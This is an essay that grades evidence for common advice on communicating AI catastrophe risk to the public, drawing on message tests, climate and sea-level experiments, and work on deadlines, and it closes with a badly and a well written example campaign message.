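Campaigners, philosophers and psychologists have often advised on how to talk to the public about an AI catastrophe, but few of them have tested their advice for AI risk specifically. The table grades six common recommendations by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Advice | Grade | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Say that a catastrophe could come within the audience's lifetime | Untested | Earlier dates for AI job losses generally did not raise support for policies |
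| Talk about harms that are already occurring | Tested on AI | Messages about jobs and children beat messages about extinction |
| Give dates honestly, as ranges | Tested only on other risks | A best and worst case made a sea-level forecast more persuasive |
| Explain why work must start early | Untested | People preferred asteroid missions that launched early |
| Show that a measure would work and that its promises will be kept | Tested only on other risks | Mostly favourable but mixed results |
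| Appeal to legacy | Tested only on other risks | Larger donations in small climate experiments |

### Appealing to the audience's own survival

In 2022, two writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, argued that its members were making the case for AI safety needlessly hard. Members often began with longtermism, the view that protecting future generations should be a key moral priority. Alexander (2022), in *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, cited a report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. On those figures, AI might kill a listener under 50 and everyone they know. Alexander thought this would move people more than being asked to care about their descendants in the year 30,000, and would focus the argument on whether the danger is real.

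Nanda (2022) argued in *Post 45* that if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within Nanda's lifetime, that alone justifies working on prevention under most moral views. Nanda's own estimate was 10–20%. The case should omit premises about future generations, because each extra premise gives the listener another chance to disagree.

Neither argument depends on support dropping when a catastrophe lies beyond people's lifetimes. A person who cares as much about 2150 as about 2050 may still find a claim about 2050 easier to accept, because it avoids the debate about what we owe the unborn.

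In a reply to Alexander's post, MacAskill warned that if AI progress slowed considerably over the next ten years, people who had promoted the danger would get a bad reputation, and those who had joined because of it might drift away. Progress has not slowed since then, but the objection applies to any campaign that depends on the danger being near. MacAskill also worried that an appeal to self-interest could backfire. Someone who cares only about people alive now might accept a small risk of disaster for a chance at a much longer and happier life, and so want AI to arrive faster.

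MacAskill cited message tests by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in which the educated public reacted about equally well to longtermism and to existential risk. One of the three best messages said that the risk from any one threat might be small in a given year, but the odds of "your children or grandchildren" facing one of them were uncomfortably high. That wording gives no date and covers a period longer than the listener's own life.

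The experiments on climate change, AI job losses and delayed policies offer little support for stressing that a catastrophe could happen within the audience's lifetime. Many Americans already expect superhuman AI soon, so they would learn nothing new. Still, none of those experiments tested a warning that AI might kill the reader. Nanda also had in mind a conversation of at least ten minutes with an interested person, who could ask questions that a leaflet can't answer.

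### Starting with harms that are already happening

Campaigners could instead talk about what AI is doing now. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, recommend this after testing 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes (jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk) to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each.

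Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. According to the abstract, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was last or second to last in most groups, and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method only ranks messages against one another, so the message that comes last may still have some effect, as with asteroids in Friedman's survey. No group read nothing, so the test can't show that even the best message made anyone more likely to act. Each theme had only three messages, so one that failed could greatly lower the theme's average. The mental health average was lowered by a line about AI being a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real.

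Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction did badly because people struggle to engage with diffuse, long-term threats. But they did not vary the date of any threat, and their ranking doesn't fit this explanation very well. Weapons of mass destruction came third, ahead of inequality and mental health, even though many people can already see AI affecting both. They also suggest that people avoid messages that remind them of death, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. In Hurlstone's climate game, players contributed more after a message about their own deaths.

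Even a popular theme may not produce political pressure. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and they rarely connected the risk to politics.

It is also unclear whether anger about present harms would help prevent a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues hope it would lead to safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, all of which could later apply to more dangerous systems. They accept that a campaign about chatbots and teenage suicide could lead only to age limits. MacAskill made a similar point about campaigns that promote a means instead of the goal. People told to eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which does not help animals.

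Some critics have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none.

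The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. The strongest sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who saw them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment found a small difference in the other direction.

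Respondents thought AI was much more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. However, the question covered only the next ten years, so someone who expected a catastrophe in 2050 would have had to call it unlikely.

The results are good evidence that campaigners can mention extinction without making the public indifferent to biased algorithms or lost jobs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the results don't settle whether mentioning extinction draws money or regulators' attention away from those problems.

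### Ranges and countdowns

Research on sea-level forecasts partly eases the worry that a wide range of dates will sound like ignorance. Lauren Howe and colleagues, whose work Stanford News (2019) describes, showed 1,174 American adults a forecast of sea-level rise. Some saw a single figure, some also saw a worst case, and some saw both a best and a worst case. Giving both ends of the range made the scientists more persuasive. But the researchers explain in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* that this benefit shrank when the scientists added that storm surges would do further damage that nobody could predict.

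That is a problem for AI forecasts, because an honest forecaster usually has to add that the catastrophe could come outside the stated range or never come at all. The width of the range may matter too. In *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals are more likely but perceived to be less certain*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues explain that a wide range is more likely to contain the right answer, but people may take it as a sign that the forecaster is unsure. Across six experiments, people's reactions depended partly on how the researchers worded the question.

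*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* recommends positive phrases, such as "a small chance", over negative ones, such as "unlikely". People tend to think a negatively phrased forecast has less evidence and scientific agreement behind it, even when the odds are the same.

Communicators could also say how many years are left instead of giving the calendar year. *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats* (Tetik and Faro, 2025) reports a field experiment in which a news platform notified 23,035 users that drought would displace 700 million people, either "by 2030" or "in 7 years". About 2.5% of users clicked when the notification gave the number of years, compared with 1.9% when it gave the calendar year. In an online experiment, 295 people chose which of two endangered species would receive a possible $100 donation. Andean bears were chosen by 54% of people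 who read how many years the bears had left, and by 41% of those who read the calendar year.

London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change* suggests that countdowns could work for other threats, but the experiments covered only environmental ones. A countdown also needs a date, and "within 15 years" sounds just as certain as "by 2041". A leaflet that says "within 15 years" also goes out of date a year after printing.

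### Deadlines, and what happens when they pass

After a 2018 United Nations climate report, many news outlets announced that the world had 12 years left to avoid catastrophe. Critics feared the deadline would make people give up. Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse tested this on more than 1,000 people, according to the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*. One group read an article that gave the deadline, another read one that mentioned and refuted it, and a control group read nothing.

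Compared with the control group, people who read about the deadline thought climate change was more serious, felt more able to do something about it and supported political action more, so the deadline did not cause widespread despair. It is less clear that the deadline itself helped, because any article about climate change might have raised support. The refutation did not significantly raise support, but this doesn't show that the two articles' effects differed. In the experiment by Bolsen and colleagues, deadlines had no overall effect.

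Very early dates can also fail because people don't believe them, as may have happened in Menon and Zhang's experiment.

Even a date that people believe may backfire if it passes without a catastrophe. The Swaddle quotes a warning that deadlines could provoke "cynical, cry-wolf responses" and damage credibility. Rode and Fischbeck (2021) reviewed predictions of climate catastrophe in *Apocalypse now? Communicating extreme forecasts*. According to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), they collected 79 predictions made since 1970, of which 48 had expired by the end of 2020. Many of the failed predictions included no uncertainty about the date.

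No one seems to have tested experimentally how audiences react to such failures, so the cry-wolf effect is plausible but unproven. AI may soon provide a real case. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, has a year in its title, although its lead author's median forecast had already moved to 2028 by the time it was published.

A campaign can make a good forecast look like a failure by presenting it as a deadline. Someone who sees a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2030 thinks it probably won't arrive by then. If the campaign's posters give only the date "2030", they will probably look wrong in 2031, even if the forecast was sound.

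People who predict an apocalypse also can't build a record of success, since nobody would be left to give them credit if they were right. Rode and Fischbeck therefore advise regularly making smaller, shorter-term predictions. AI forecasters could do this by predicting what next year's systems will be able to do and then publishing how accurate their predictions were.

### Explaining why work must start early

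Communicators can explain that preparation may need to start years before the danger arrives, since someone who expects dangerous AI in 2050 may think there are two decades to spare. Suppose inspectors need ten years to learn how to test very advanced systems, and the danger could come at any time from 2032 to 2060. The latest safe starting date is then somewhere between 2022 and 2050. Because nobody knows where in that range it falls, uncertainty about when the danger will come is a poor reason to wait.

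Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that regulators should deal with AI's immediate and long-term risks together because early decisions about a technology can limit later choices. Price also defends a general rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it.

Price cites the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 as one example. An engineer, Roger Boisjoly, had warned about the seals on its booster rockets six months earlier. The day before the launch, he and other engineers argued for hours that it was too cold to fly, but managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA at least had procedures for weighing such a warning, though they failed. Price noted that no institutions could yet do this for AI.

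A sceptic could object that this rule would require us to prepare for every disaster anyone can imagine. Price's answer is to listen to experts, but that works less well when respected experts disagree. The public may also find the argument less convincing for AI than for asteroids. People preferred early launches against an asteroid, but they could easily picture both the danger and the remedy.

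### Making the promise believable

Doubt about whether later governments will keep their promises seems to explain part of the public's reluctance to support long-term reforms. A campaign should therefore say who will carry out a measure and what will stop them from abandoning it. AI companies may be a poor choice for this role, because in a five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. A law that requires outside inspection would probably reassure more people than a company's promise to test itself, although no one seems to have compared the two in an experiment.

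Nobody can honestly guarantee that a particular measure would prevent an AI catastrophe. NASA could point to a spacecraft that had moved an asteroid, but supporters of AI inspections can promise only what they control, such as how many systems they will test next year and when they will publish the results.

Climate campaigners have an easier task than people warning about distant AI risk. The article that refuted the 12-year deadline also made people feel more able to help, perhaps because it explained that any action, at any time, makes a difference. That message fits climate change, where every tonne of carbon dioxide avoided does some good, but a safety measure that almost keeps an AI system under control may achieve nothing.

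### Appealing to legacy

In climate experiments, people gave somewhat more after writing about their own legacy, but reading a message from the future may do less. In one experiment, people read AI-generated letters written as if from someone living in the future, in some cases their own child. The letters increased concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on donations or support for climate policy. They also made a good outcome seem less likely.

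The nearest evidence on AI comes from a message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which Americans aged 65 or over with adult children responded especially strongly to messages about jobs and children. Most of them have presumably retired, so they were probably worried about other people's jobs. A campaign might therefore reach them more easily by talking about their grandchildren than about their own reputations. That appeal differs from the one in the legacy experiments and would need its own test.

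### Why climate results may not carry over

Most of the favourable evidence comes from climate change, and it may not hold for AI. Climate communicators can point to a century of temperature records or a flood in the next town, but there is no such record for an AI catastrophe. Current AI harms, such as job losses and harmful chatbots, are not milder versions of losing control of a superintelligent system, whereas today's heatwaves are milder versions of later ones. A message about AI catastrophe therefore depends more on trust in the forecaster.

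Experts also disagree more about the date. Just rewording a survey question can shift AI researchers' combined forecast by decades. A range that covers this disagreement may be too wide to reassure anyone, even if people like being given a best and worst case for sea levels.

Finally, many AI forecasts are already for dates within most adults' lifetimes. Messages may therefore have little room to make the threat seem closer, so this approach might not work for AI even if it worked for climate change.

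Campaigns can test how their own messages about distant AI risk affect support, as long as they include a group that reads no message and measure an action, such as signing a petition. They would need roughly 1,600 people for each version to have a good chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in the share who sign.

### Shortening a forecast to win support

Communicators should not give an earlier date than the evidence supports. People who pay for prevention are entitled to the best available estimate, and a false date can lead them to spend money on emergency measures when slower research would do more good. The experiments also give little reason to expect an earlier date to increase their support.

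Price's rule also makes exaggeration unnecessary. If a small chance of a huge disaster justifies precautions, a campaigner can say that the chance is small. It would also be dishonest for someone who privately expects dangerous AI in three years to say twenty to sound moderate.

### One message, written badly and then well

Suppose a panel of forecasters sees a 25% chance that AI will outperform people at almost all work before 2032, a 50% chance that this will happen between 2032 and 2060, and a 25% chance that it will happen later or never. If it does happen, they see a 5% chance that people will lose control of AI and billions will die. A campaign wants a law requiring independent safety tests. (All the details are invented.) It could write:

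> Scientists warn that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030. We are unlikely to survive, and nobody can say how bad it will get. Act now, before it's too late!

On the panel's figures, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is at most 25% of 5%, or about 1 in 80. The message presents it as certain, so the campaign will almost certainly look foolish in 2031. Readers who do believe the message may decide that four years is too short for anything to work, especially as it mentions no remedy. It also says that nobody can tell how bad the catastrophe will get, which resembles the remark about storm surges that made the sea-level forecast less persuasive.

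A better version would be:

> AI may one day do almost any job better than people can. Forecasters see an even chance that this will happen between 2032 and 2060, but it could be sooner, later or never. If it happens, there is about a 1 in 20 chance that we will lose control of AI and billions of people will die. Inspectors need about ten years to learn how to test such systems, so they should start now. A new law would require companies to let independent inspectors test their systems before release. Each household would pay $5 a year into a fund reserved for this work, and the inspectors would publish their results every year.

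This version won't look wrong if nothing has happened by 2031. It doesn't need to stress that readers might live to see the danger, because most can work that out themselves. It explains why an uncertain date is no reason to wait, what the law would do and cost, and what would happen to the money. People could check the yearly results long before 2060. The campaign could begin by saying that the same tests would also catch chatbots that harm teenagers, but only if that is true.

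The honest version is much longer and may reach fewer people. Rode and Fischbeck found that apocalyptic forecasts had a smaller presence online when they mentioned uncertainty. For a poster, the campaign could shorten the message to three sentences: "Dangerous AI could arrive in 5 years, in 50, or never. Learning to test it will take 10 years. Let's start now."
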